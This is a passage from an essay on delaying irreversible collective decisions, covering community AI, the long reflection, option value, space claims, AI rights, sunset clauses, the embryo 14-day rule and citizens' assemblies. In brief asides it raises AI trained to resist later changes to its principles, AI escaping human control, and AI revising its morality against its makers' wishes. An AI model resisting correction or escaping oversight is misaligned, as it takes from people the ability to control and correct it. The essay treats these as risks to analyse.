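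Communities can also help to train a model without gaining control over it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) examines a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped to shape an AI that generates pictures of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and majority votes turned their judgements into training data. People preferred the new model's images to the old one's more often than not. But many of their comparisons came out neutral, which can mean that the picture shows too little or that people disagree, and training on winners and losers doesn't record these reasons.

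Mushkani therefore distinguishes a model whose answers reflect many views from a process in which communities have authority over the model. A designer can apply this distinction by asking whether the community can change the categories, whether anyone records dissent, and whether the community can refuse an update.

A community could also adapt an open model, which anyone can download, and run it on its own computers. That protects the community from sudden changes by a company, but the model keeps most of what it learned in its original training. Training a model from scratch gives more independence but costs far more. Swiss public institutions did so with Apertus, which they released openly in 2025, but a district of thirty families could not afford to. Small communities also have too little text of their own, so they would have to train mostly on the same internet text as everyone else.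 For most of them, the realistic choice is to share the cost of a model with a few other communities and keep some decisions free of AI.

An authority that wants to know how many independent communities it has should test their models. It could ask each model fifty moral questions, including some that the local profile doesn't cover, and see whether the answers lean the same way. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, because those models can also resemble each other.

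### How to recognise failure

Separate communities can drift to extremes. When people who already agree discuss a question, they tend to end up holding a stronger version of their original view, an effect known as group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. In anonymous answers afterwards, the Boulder groups had generally moved left, the Colorado Springs groups had moved right, and views within each group had become more alike. This happens partly because like-minded people mostly hear arguments for one side, and an AI following the community's own value profile could keep supplying more of them.

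Organisers can detect polarisation by asking members for their private views before and after each period of discussion. If opinion nearly always moves further in the direction it already leaned, members are probably reinforcing each other more than they are learning. Another sign is that members can no longer explain why outsiders disagree. Either would be a reason to hold the next exchange sooner.

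Oppression inside a community is harder to see, because its victims may be the least able to speak to outsiders. Inspectors should worry if they can never talk to members alone, if the same few people always speak for everyone, or if no complaint ever reaches an outside court. Who leaves matters as well as how many. If most of those who leave are young women, the rules are probably hardest on them.

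A formal right to leave can also be hard to use in practice. About 85% of Amish young people choose baptism, perhaps because they like the life, or perhaps because leaving would mean losing their family and looking for work with eight years of schooling. Those who leave before baptism have broken no vow and can usually keep seeing their parents, but those who leave afterwards can expect shunning. A low departure rate is therefore weak evidence that people are free to leave. Inspectors would learn more by asking people a year after they left whether they have work, housing and contact with their relatives, and by finding out how many tried to leave and went back. Where AI is in daily use, inspectors should also check that children can reach some source of advice that the community doesn't control.

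The last danger arises when communities come back together. After ten years apart, neither can be sure how the other has changed. If one side has decided to win the exchange instead of learning from it, it has reason to hide this, and the other side knows it. AI makes the suspicion more reasonable, because delegates could use it to tailor arguments to their hosts' weak points. Both communities may then avoid an exchange they would have enjoyed.

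The early signs are that meetings slip from spring to autumn, only officials attend, and each side wants the other to open its records first. This is easier to prevent than to fix. Communities can agree on the date and terms of the exchange before they separate, and a few people can keep moving between them, as Amish ministers do. Communities can also publish how they reached their views, including what they used AI for, so that visitors can follow each step of the reasoning. These measures don't prove good faith, but a community that still has doubts can listen to its neighbour and wait a year before adopting anything. Waiting does little harm unless the decision is urgent.

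## Choosing which decisions to slow down

Most decisions aren't worth delaying. A town that sets its bus fares too high can lower them next year, and a long debate beforehand would be worse than the mistake. Delay is useful when a decision is irreversible and people have a real chance of learning something while they wait. The most ambitious proposal for delay would postpone humanity's largest decisions for centuries, and its weaknesses help show which decisions a society should slow down.

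### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the long reflection in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a permanent dystopia. He thinks humanity should first reach "existential security" by making that risk very low and keeping it there. He calls zero risk an impossible target in a passage quoted in *What is existential security?*. Once safe, people would take their time working out which future is best or, if they could not agree, which one best reconciles their views. Ord guesses that this deserves "centuries (or more)" before any major irreversible change, according to the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022).

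MacAskill gave more detail in two interviews from 2018, which MichaelA (2020) excerpts in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He would postpone settling other star systems and committing civilisation to any single plan. In one interview he imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. He argued that such a wait is very short if humanity could last for billions of years. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, or hand them over very gradually. He thought it reckless to tell a brilliant AI to work out what is right and then do it.

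Society may not be able to reach safety first and reflect afterwards. EA Forum's *Long reflection* points out that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space or global government, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. A world police force that could stop anyone from making a biological weapon could probably also stop anyone from arguing that the force be abolished. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that some moral philosophy can't wait for safety. People who think creating a miserable life is much worse than failing to create a happy one will fear a permanent dystopia more than extinction, and so will choose different risks to reduce first.

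MacAskill now questions whether safety should come so far ahead of everything else. In *Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future after survival will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best achievable value (20% of 10%), while making the future after survival as good as possible would add 72% (80% of 90%). He says these numbers are close to his own views, though he thinks improving the future is probably harder than ensuring survival.

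### Viatopia

In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposed a broader idea that he calls viatopia, from words meaning "by way of this place". It is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for it to being a teenager who doesn't know what work she wants to do but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

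MacAskill suggests that a society in viatopia would have goods that help with almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has gone badly in the past, and with fixing one urgent problem at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

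Viatopia also has a formal definition, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. No official could measure this. In practice, viatopia differs from the long reflection by setting conditions instead of a length of time. MacAskill thinks it unwise to assume that viatopia must last long, because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that reflection might take little calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post by one of his colleagues at Forethought, suggests that AI could eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they would make alone in 1,000.

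How much time AI saves depends on the question. An AI could find every known objection to a theory of population ethics overnight, but it can't shorten the decades that a new family law takes to show its effects. People also need time to understand an argument before they can judge it. Accepting the AI's conclusion on trust would replace collective reflection with reliance on one source. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are so bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and so unaware of it, that even AI that sincerely helped them think would not be enough.

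### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. *Metis AI* (2026) traces one version to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. Fruit flies, locusts and zebrafish can make a similar trade-off by putting off a choice between two places while they gather information about both, according to *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026).

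Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. The dam would supply electricity, but it would drown a forest and several old villages that people may come to care about more. There is a 60% chance that the country will be glad of the dam, which would be worth 100, and a 40% chance that it will regret it, which would be worth −80. Nobody can restore a drowned valley. The expected value of building now is:

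0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28

That looks like a good reason to build. But suppose that in ten years the country will know which way it feels. The government can then build only if people want the dam. Ten years without the electricity would reduce the gain from 100 to 90, so the expected value of waiting is:

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54

Waiting avoids a 40% chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 32. It also gives up 10 in the 60% of cases where the dam is a good idea, or 6 on average. The option value, net of the loss from delay, is therefore 26. Small changes to the example can make waiting the worse choice.

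| What is different | Build now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 54 | Wait |
| Delay costs 60 instead of 10, because the dam would also prevent deadly floods | 28 | 24 | Build |
| There is only a 10% chance of learning anything in ten years | 28 | 25.2 | Build |
| The country can remove an unwanted dam, for a total loss of 10 instead of 80 | 56 | 54 | Build |

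In the third row, the government usually learns nothing and builds anyway, which is worth only 22 after ten years. Waiting beats building now only if the chance of learning the answer is above about 19%.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, adds a third choice of paying for a small trial before committing. The government in the third row could build a small dam on a side stream. If this trial cost 5 and raised the chance of learning the answer from 10% to 60%, it would be worth 36.2, more than building the full dam or waiting. Waiting often teaches people little unless somebody tries something. For example, almost nobody tested the ulcer theory for two decades.

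The calculation also assumes that whoever decides later will choose well. If a dam company will own the valley in ten years, keeping the choice open is worth little to the villagers. MichaelA quotes a similar objection to the long reflection from Lukas Gloor, a researcher who worries about futures containing great suffering. If thoughtful and modest people are going to control the future, he argues, they will avoid most bad outcomes anyway. The danger is that events will pass a point of no return while somebody else is in charge, in which case wise successors never get to use the option left for them.

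### What the critics get right

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson argues that irreversible change is common and mostly happens without anybody deciding on it. Millions of small choices influence each other and, within a few decades, add up to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. The car, for example, spread without any parliament voting to rebuild every city around it.

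Hanson says that preventing all such change for centuries would require a government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to an unchanging world and come to think it was right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block this every time, and a safeguard against value lock-in would then have caused it.

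Limiting the ban to changes that nobody could ever reverse, as its defenders might propose, would be hard because a society with enough money and agreement could reverse almost anything short of extinction. It is easier to slow a short list of decisions that particular people are about to make, and Hanson allows that this might be possible in a few areas for limited times. But this safeguard will not slow most irreversible change, including any gradual shift in values caused by AI. Annual surveys may detect such a shift, but it involves no single decision to postpone.

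Other critics think a long halt would make people worse at moral thinking. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to work on. Practical work also exposes bad reasoning, as when an engineer's bridge falls down. And if the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons.

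History partly supports these critics. Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned against the British slave trade, searched the muster rolls of slave ships to show how many sailors died on them. His evidence came from a trade that was still active and contested. But this is an objection to stopping everything, and under a ban on settling other stars, people could still build bridges, start companies and try new ways to live. The danger returns if the list of postponed decisions keeps growing, which may happen because some people will profit from every delay.

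*Reading List Preview* asks who the "we" in Ord's proposal is. People who enjoy long moral discussion would probably run it, and they might lose sympathy for those who don't and treat disagreement as a sign that someone hasn't thought enough. Any institution that decides what to delay will face the same temptation.

### Four questions to ask

The dam example and the critics' objections suggest a test that a legislature, a court or a regulator could use.

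**Can the decision be undone?** People who have gained wealth or power from a law may be able to block its repeal, even if repealing it is easy on paper. Whoever applies this test should ask who would have to agree to a reversal and whether they would have any reason to.

Decisions often become harder to reverse over time. If a decision would be easy to reverse for the first five years, it may be better to go ahead with it and review it in the fourth year than to delay it.

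**Will we learn more by waiting?** Supporters of a delay should say what they expect to find out, how, and by when. If no finding could change their minds, they want a ban and should argue for one. Waiting won't help a society already caught in the feedback loop described earlier.

The people who delay a decision may not be the ones harmed by the delay. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade, but only after Henry Dundas had added the word "gradually". The trade continued until 1807. The politicians who wanted more time lost nothing by it, while ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans into slavery.

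The vote of 1792 also shows that carrying on as before is a decision, and can be the irreversible one, since nobody could give those people their lives back. A legislature should therefore put the four questions to the existing arrangement as well as to the proposed change. If waiting causes serious harm to people who haven't agreed to it, it is usually better to act at once in whatever way is easiest to revise.

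### Claims to space resources

MacAskill makes his main practical suggestions for delay in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), and space is the clearest case. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system, and MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever seizes them first will keep them.

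Some of these steps can't be undone. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, who opposes early settlement in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), gives two examples, sending microbes to seed life around distant stars and launching probes that copy themselves. He would not allow such projects until someone had demonstrated reliable ways to limit the suffering they could cause. A court could, however, cancel a claim to a single asteroid, at least while the owner was still weaker than the court.

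People would probably learn a great deal by waiting, because hardly anybody has thought about how to divide a galaxy. MacAskill puts the remaining life of the stars at about a hundred trillion years, so a thousand-year wait would use up only one part in a hundred billion of that time. But people alive now would lose more by waiting to use resources near the earth, which could make them richer, and a settlement that could survive a disaster on earth would be a kind of insurance.

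These answers favour a long delay for anything that leaves the solar system, a shorter one for large claims inside it, and none for satellites or scientific probes. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty signed now might be worse than one written later with the help of better AI. That is a good argument against dividing up space now, but a pause on claims would leave the better treaty possible. Without a pause, there may be little left to negotiate. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if rival groups rush to settle space, agreeing on a period of reflection afterwards could become far harder.

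Very few parties would have to agree to a pause at first. An episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. This concentration makes a pause easier to arrange, but it also gives the leader less reason to accept one, which is a problem for any safeguard among rivals.

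### Legal rights for AI systems

MacAskill thinks some decisions about AI rights will come soon, partly because companies are already legal persons and there may be economic reasons to give capable AI agents similar rights. The term "AI rights" covers several very different things, and the result of the test is different for each.

Voting rights for AI systems are the strongest candidate for delay. AI systems can be copied, so they could soon outnumber human voters and decide every election. Taking the vote away would then require the consent of the new majority. An owner could also run a million copies of one system to win a local council. During a delay, researchers may learn much more about whether such systems have interests and how to count copies. The right to own property or earn wages falls between voting rights and decisions that are easy to reverse. A court could cancel a contract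 made by an AI agent, but it would struggle to unwind an economy in which such agents owned most of the companies.

There is less reason to delay protecting AI systems from mistreatment. Forethought mentions a right not to suffer and a right to be switched off on request, both of which are fairly cheap and easy to withdraw if they turn out to be unnecessary. If AI systems can suffer, delay harms them, and they have no vote. MacAskill expects companies to train them not to complain, so that the companies can keep owning them.

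A permanent refusal of AI rights deserves as much suspicion as a permanent grant. Owners used to profiting from AI labour won't want to give up those profits, and a ban on all AI rights today would strengthen their position. So it makes sense to introduce modest protections now and postpone both votes for AI and any law that rules out rights for good. The main risk is giving AI systems too many rights too early, which could make it harder for people to keep control of them.

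### Fixed values in widely used AI

A chatbot that answers questions about divorce or euthanasia already favours some values, even if nobody chose them, so its provider can't put off giving it values. The provider can, however, postpone steps that would make those values permanent, such as training a system to resist later changes to its principles or persuading a legislature to write one moral code into every system.

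The choice of an AI model's values can be hard to reverse, even though a company can retrain the model within months. If hundreds of millions of people have spent ten years taking advice from the same system, some of them will have taken on its values, and retraining the model won't change them back. Companies also can't recall an open model that people have downloaded.

The learning question has the clearest answer of the three cases. According to 80,000 Hours' (2026) summary of an interview recorded that February, MacAskill thinks that permanently fixing today's best guesses could build in errors that nobody can see yet.

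But an AI with no firm values is also dangerous, because it will serve whoever controls it. MacAskill points out that most people would prefer a president with advisers of good character to one surrounded by yes-men. He also thinks that if AI ever escaped human control, it would matter a great deal whether it cared about people. If providers decided that the question of which values to give an AI was too hard, and didn't even make it refuse to help with a coup, the delay would harm users.

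MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about morality and able to improve its views, because an AI can correct slightly wrong reasoning but will tend to preserve slightly wrong values. He doubts that companies will build this, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. It also conflicts with control, because an AI that revises its own morality may reach conclusions its makers would want to reverse, and collective reflection would then happen inside the machine.

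For now, a provider should give its AI definite values, publish them, and keep the ability to change them. A few firm prohibitions, such as one against helping anybody seize power by force, don't conflict with keeping the values changeable, because they protect people's ability to reconsider everything else.

When a society decides whether to make any values permanent, the opinions of an AI system's users will be poor evidence, because the system may have shaped those opinions. Their approval would be stronger evidence if communities that had used a different model, or none, had reached the same view.

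## Writing a delay into law

Legislatures have mostly used repeated votes, expiry dates and outright limits to slow decisions down. Some of these measures have barely delayed anyone, but one limit has held for more than thirty years.

### Voting twice, with an election between

Sweden and Denmark both require parliament to pass a constitutional change twice in identical words, with a general election between the votes. The election gives voters a chance to remove the politicians who proposed the change. *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, a guide from the Swedish parliament, says the delay is meant to allow time for reflection before anything changes.

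Sweden has often amended its constitution despite the rule. Regner (1994), in *Juridik och politik*, opened an account of that year's proposals with roughly the words "No election without constitutional reforms", and seven packages of amendments were pending when Swedes voted in September 2026. Until now a simple majority of those voting has been enough in both parliamentary votes. A third of the members could force a referendum on election day, but Ruotsi, in *Defending Democracy*, noted in 2023 that they had never done so. Most amendments have had broad support across the parties, so an election seldom threatens them.

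An election is also an imprecise way to consult voters about one amendment. In 2026 a single package combined a constitutional right to abortion with wider powers to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and to restrict criminal associations. A voter who wanted only the abortion amendment had no good way to show it. Parliament passed the package on 20 May and again on 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The wait lasted less than six months, including the summer holidays.

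Denmark adds a referendum, in which a majority of voters must approve the change and the yes votes must come from at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote, so low turnout can defeat a change. The threshold used to be 45%. In 1939 about 92% of voters approved a new constitution, but they made up only 44.5% of the electorate, and the reform fell about 12,000 votes short. In 1953 a similar reform passed with 45.8%. Danes have since used the same procedure to change the rules of royal succession, but the main constitution has not changed since 1953.

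Both countries impose nearly the same delay, so the delay can't explain why one amends its constitution at almost every election and the other almost never does. The referendum threshold probably explains much of the difference, partly because politicians don't attempt changes they expect to fail. A drafter should therefore decide separately how long people must wait and how many must agree.

Sweden has just made its own rule stricter. From April 2027 the second vote will need two-thirds of all members, and the first will have to take place at least four months before the election. The abortion package would have missed that deadline by a week. The Riksdag committee report *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* justifies the change on the grounds that public opinion could turn against democracy and the rule of law, as it had in several other countries before sudden constitutional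 changes. The committee declined to make any provision unchangeable. The government had argued that even rights need adjusting, and that a constitution nobody can update loses its authority.

The Sweden Democrats objected that a fairly small minority could now block urgent or technical changes. They are right that a minority could do this, since 117 of the 349 members will be enough. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the new rule passed by 284 to 61, which is more than the two-thirds majority it requires for later changes. But relaxing the rule will also take two-thirds.

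### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It lets a society act now and requires a later legislature to decide again.

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that every major new law or institution that responds to advanced AI should lapse after perhaps twenty years unless lawmakers reauthorise it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

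MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, a twenty-year law could be badly out of date after five years. But faster computers don't make people think faster. If computation determined when a law expired, citizens might have only a few months to consider renewing it, and a company with enough data centres could deliberately make it expire sooner. Computation works better as a trigger for an early review than as a measure of how long people have had to think.

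Legislatures may renew expiring laws out of habit. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and kept versions of it in force until a permanent law replaced it at the start of this century. The United States gave sixteen of the surveillance powers in its 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. But the American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because Congress did nothing, and the remaining Patriot Act powers lapsed in 2020. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often expiring laws are renewed. They do show that whichever side benefits from inaction has an advantage.

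Sunset clauses can also help moral reform. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended hanging for murder for five years. The death penalty would have come back in 1970 unless both Houses voted otherwise. Members who doubted abolition could support a trial, and in December 1969 both Houses made abolition permanent.

### Fourteen days

One of the longest-lasting limits on a new technology concerns human embryos. After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what researchers should be allowed to do. Its 1984 report proposed that nobody should grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, requiring research to stop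 at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever is earlier, and many other countries copied it.

Warnock might have chosen another stage of embryo development as the limit for research, but she wanted a limit that anybody could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14". Laboratories also need a licence, so the regulator knows who has embryos and can inspect their records.

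Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, admires how the rule has lasted for well over three decades. For most of that period, though, it restricted scientists very little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. Teams in Cambridge and New York first grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016, and stopped because of the rule. A limit is much easier to agree on before anybody can reach it, which is a good reason to write limits on settling other stars now.

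Pressure to move the limit grew once scientists could reach it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the fixed limit from its guidelines, which are influential but have no legal force, and recommended reviewing longer experiments case by case, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Limit on lab-grown human embryos dropped by stem-cell body* reports. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has since recommended that Parliament raise the legal limit to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *PET in the news*.

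Supporters of an extension expect to learn more about early development and disease. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for the change, adds that the present limit deters even research that would stay within it, because permission and funding are harder to get for projects that come close to 14 days. *Weekly reads*, a post by a stem-cell researcher, calls an open-ended limit needlessly risky but sees merit in 28 days, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and gives researchers a clear place to stop.

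The public may be willing too. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a British exercise in which 70 people spent 15 hours considering the limit with scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. Most supported some extension or change. The sample was small, but the participants had thought about the issue for far longer than people answering a poll.

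People who accepted 14 days as a compromise in 1990 have some reason to feel cheated, because the limit is giving way just as it has started to matter. Others can reply that the limit was always provisional, since nobody had seen a two-week embryo in a dish when it was set. The 1990 Act does little to settle the dispute. Parliament set no date for a review, so the question came back when laboratories were ready for it. Parliament also did not anticipate embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, which resemble embryos closely enough to be useful but may not legally count as embryos.

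### When a limit had no owner

Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo's genes so that the resulting person can pass the change to their children. Scientists at an international summit in Washington in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus". They did not assign anyone to decide whether that consensus existed.

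In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed in 2019. Most scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In March 2019 eighteen researchers called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of perhaps five years, after which any country that wanted to go ahead would first have to give notice and hold a public debate. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, but neither the new law nor He's sentence could reverse the changes to the children's genes.

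The United States has a different kind of limit, a ban that expires every year unless Congress renews it. Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to use gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. When a House subcommittee dropped the ban in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks.

He broke a professional standard that was not enforced by licensing or inspection, whereas an embryo researcher in Britain who went past day 14 would commit a crime and risk their laboratory's licence. That difference probably matters most, though researchers had little reason to try to break the 14-day rule while doing so was impossible.

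### Who may lift a delay

Whoever can end a delay largely controls it. For the most powerful AI systems, the obvious candidates for that power are the companies that build them and the governments that regulate them, but both are in a race. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose giving the power to end a delay to a citizens' assembly instead. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and national governments.

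They reason that companies can't slow down while rivals continue, and that the US and Chinese governments each fear giving the other the lead. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. The hunters all prefer the stag and settle for a hare only when they stop trusting the others, so they need assurance that everyone is still at their post.

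Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. With three rivals, each 80% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all of them do is 0.8³, or about 51%, which is below that threshold. Good verification could raise that chance.

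But suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 12. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, by 6 if the rival races and by 2 if it waits, so trust alone can't sustain the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how MacAskill describes the problem between the United States and China. He expects that each would soon discover the other's cheating and could respond in the next round. Much of the disagreement is about whether a secret lead would be worth more than a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang think such a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

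Some argue that assurance that a delay is being kept requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Some companies have offered outside evaluators access to their systems, but evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. A citizens' assembly has no commercial reason to hide a breach, but it would still depend on technical experts to find one, and Beijing and Washington would each have to believe that the other's citizens were speaking freely.

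The proposal also needs a mandate. The United Nations is the natural host, but the bodies that Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* are a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a forum where countries look for agreement. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, is trying to add citizen deliberation to that system. Americans might support a slower pace, since 55% to 77% of adults in five 2026 polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

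Enforcement is harder still. Landemore's earlier essay that summer, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, described a global consultation that would end in a citizens' assembly and a constitution for AI. No court could enforce the constitution, but like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain weight over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. These penalties would hurt a country that buys its chips far more than the country whose companies design most of them. The AI race may also be over before the constitution gains that weight.

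The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for focusing on randomly chosen assemblies and neglecting lasting publics. Assemblies disband when their work is done, but a delay needs people who will keep defending it, like the Quakers who petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783 and were still campaigning decades later.

An assembly could work better with a smaller role within ordinary law. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who may have to act in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials kept to those limits. A legislature could also require that an assembly publish its advice before the legislature lifts a delay. Courts could enforce that requirement, and the decision would stay with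 legislators, whom voters can remove.

### Five choices for the drafter

| Choice | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Use something an outsider can check, such as a number of days. "Broad societal consensus" is too vague. |
| Length | Count in calendar time, and set a review date before the limit starts to bind. |
| Decision-maker | Name one. If several bodies must agree, count how few people could block a change. |
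| Exception | Require support from outside the government, and make it expire. |
| Default at expiry | Choose it deliberately, because whoever benefits from inaction will often win. |

The trigger can also be conditional. MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming space resources might begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries may accept a limit more easily if it doesn't bind them yet, provided they also agree now on who will measure the space economy.

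Even a carefully drafted delay favours the status quo. People who are content with things as they are need only stall, as Dundas's supporters did when they made abolition of the slave trade "gradual". An expiry date helps only if the default when the delay ends doesn't favour them too.

Some delays need emergency exceptions, but these exceptions can defeat any delay. Sweden has a fairly good model for limiting them. In November 2026 it adopted new powers for serious crises in peacetime, which let parliament authorize the government to issue special rules. Parliament can do this only by a qualified majority and can withdraw the permission at any time (Riksdag, *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap*, 2026). Critics still fear that a future government could abuse these powers (Johansson, *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*, 2026). The danger is greatest when a frightened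 parliament renews them as easily as Britain renewed its "temporary" terrorism law.

Someone may also do what the law forbids during the delay and dare the authorities to undo it. Prison sentences deter some people, but a drafter can often do more by ensuring that the act gains them nothing. If a law states that no claim to an asteroid made during the delay will ever be valid, companies have much less reason to rush there.

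### A model clause

Votes for AI systems were the strongest candidate for delay in the previous section, and one country can legislate on them alone. A clause for its constitution might read:

> 1. No AI system may vote in a public election, whether directly or through a company or a person bound to follow its instructions.
> 2. Parliament may repeal this section only by passing the same bill twice, at least twelve months apart, with a general election between the votes.
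> 3. This section expires after fifteen years. Parliament may renew it by a simple majority for up to ten years at a time, after publishing the advice of a citizens' assembly chosen by lot.
> 4. A vote cast in breach of this section is void.

The clause has to be part of the constitution, because a later law can override an ordinary one. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. In 2019, after failing three times to get two-thirds, the government passed a short act by simple majority and held the election.

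The clause does only moderately well at keeping the status quo from continuing by default. If AI systems turn out to have interests, the delay will harm them and they will have no say in renewing it, and Parliament may renew it out of habit. The assembly's advice at least means that someone has to restate the reasons for the delay in public. The clause doesn't prevent Parliament from protecting AI systems against mistreatment in the meantime. If the clause expired, ordinary election law would still exclude AI systems from voting, but Parliament could then change that law in the ordinary way.

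The clause has no emergency exception, because it is hard to think of an emergency that would make it urgent to give AI systems the vote.

The fait accompli is the most likely failure, and it would probably come through companies. Some places already let businesses vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one man voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies that owned property there. An AI system that ran a thousand companies could do the same, which is why the clause's first line covers indirect votes and its last line cancels them. Courts would still have to find out who was actually giving the instructions. The clause also can't cover citizens who freely ask a chatbot how to vote and take its advice. If millions of people ask the same chatbot, its advice could decide an election.

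## Limiting the influence of any one AI provider

The law can limit the share of the population that any one AI provider reaches, so that nobody can steer most people at once by misusing a chatbot, although a constitution can't stop voters from taking a popular chatbot's advice.

Limits on the size of AI providers do less to prevent people's moral views from narrowing when the providers' models give much the same advice. Even with five companies, people would in effect have one source of influence. A regulator therefore needs to know both how large each provider is and how much its answers differ from its rivals'.

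### What to measure

Estimates of ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market in 2026 range from under half to more than four-fifths.

| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to generative AI websites, October (Similarweb) | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Market for AI assistant apps, end of May (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions across six chatbots, September (Graphite) | over 81% | | |

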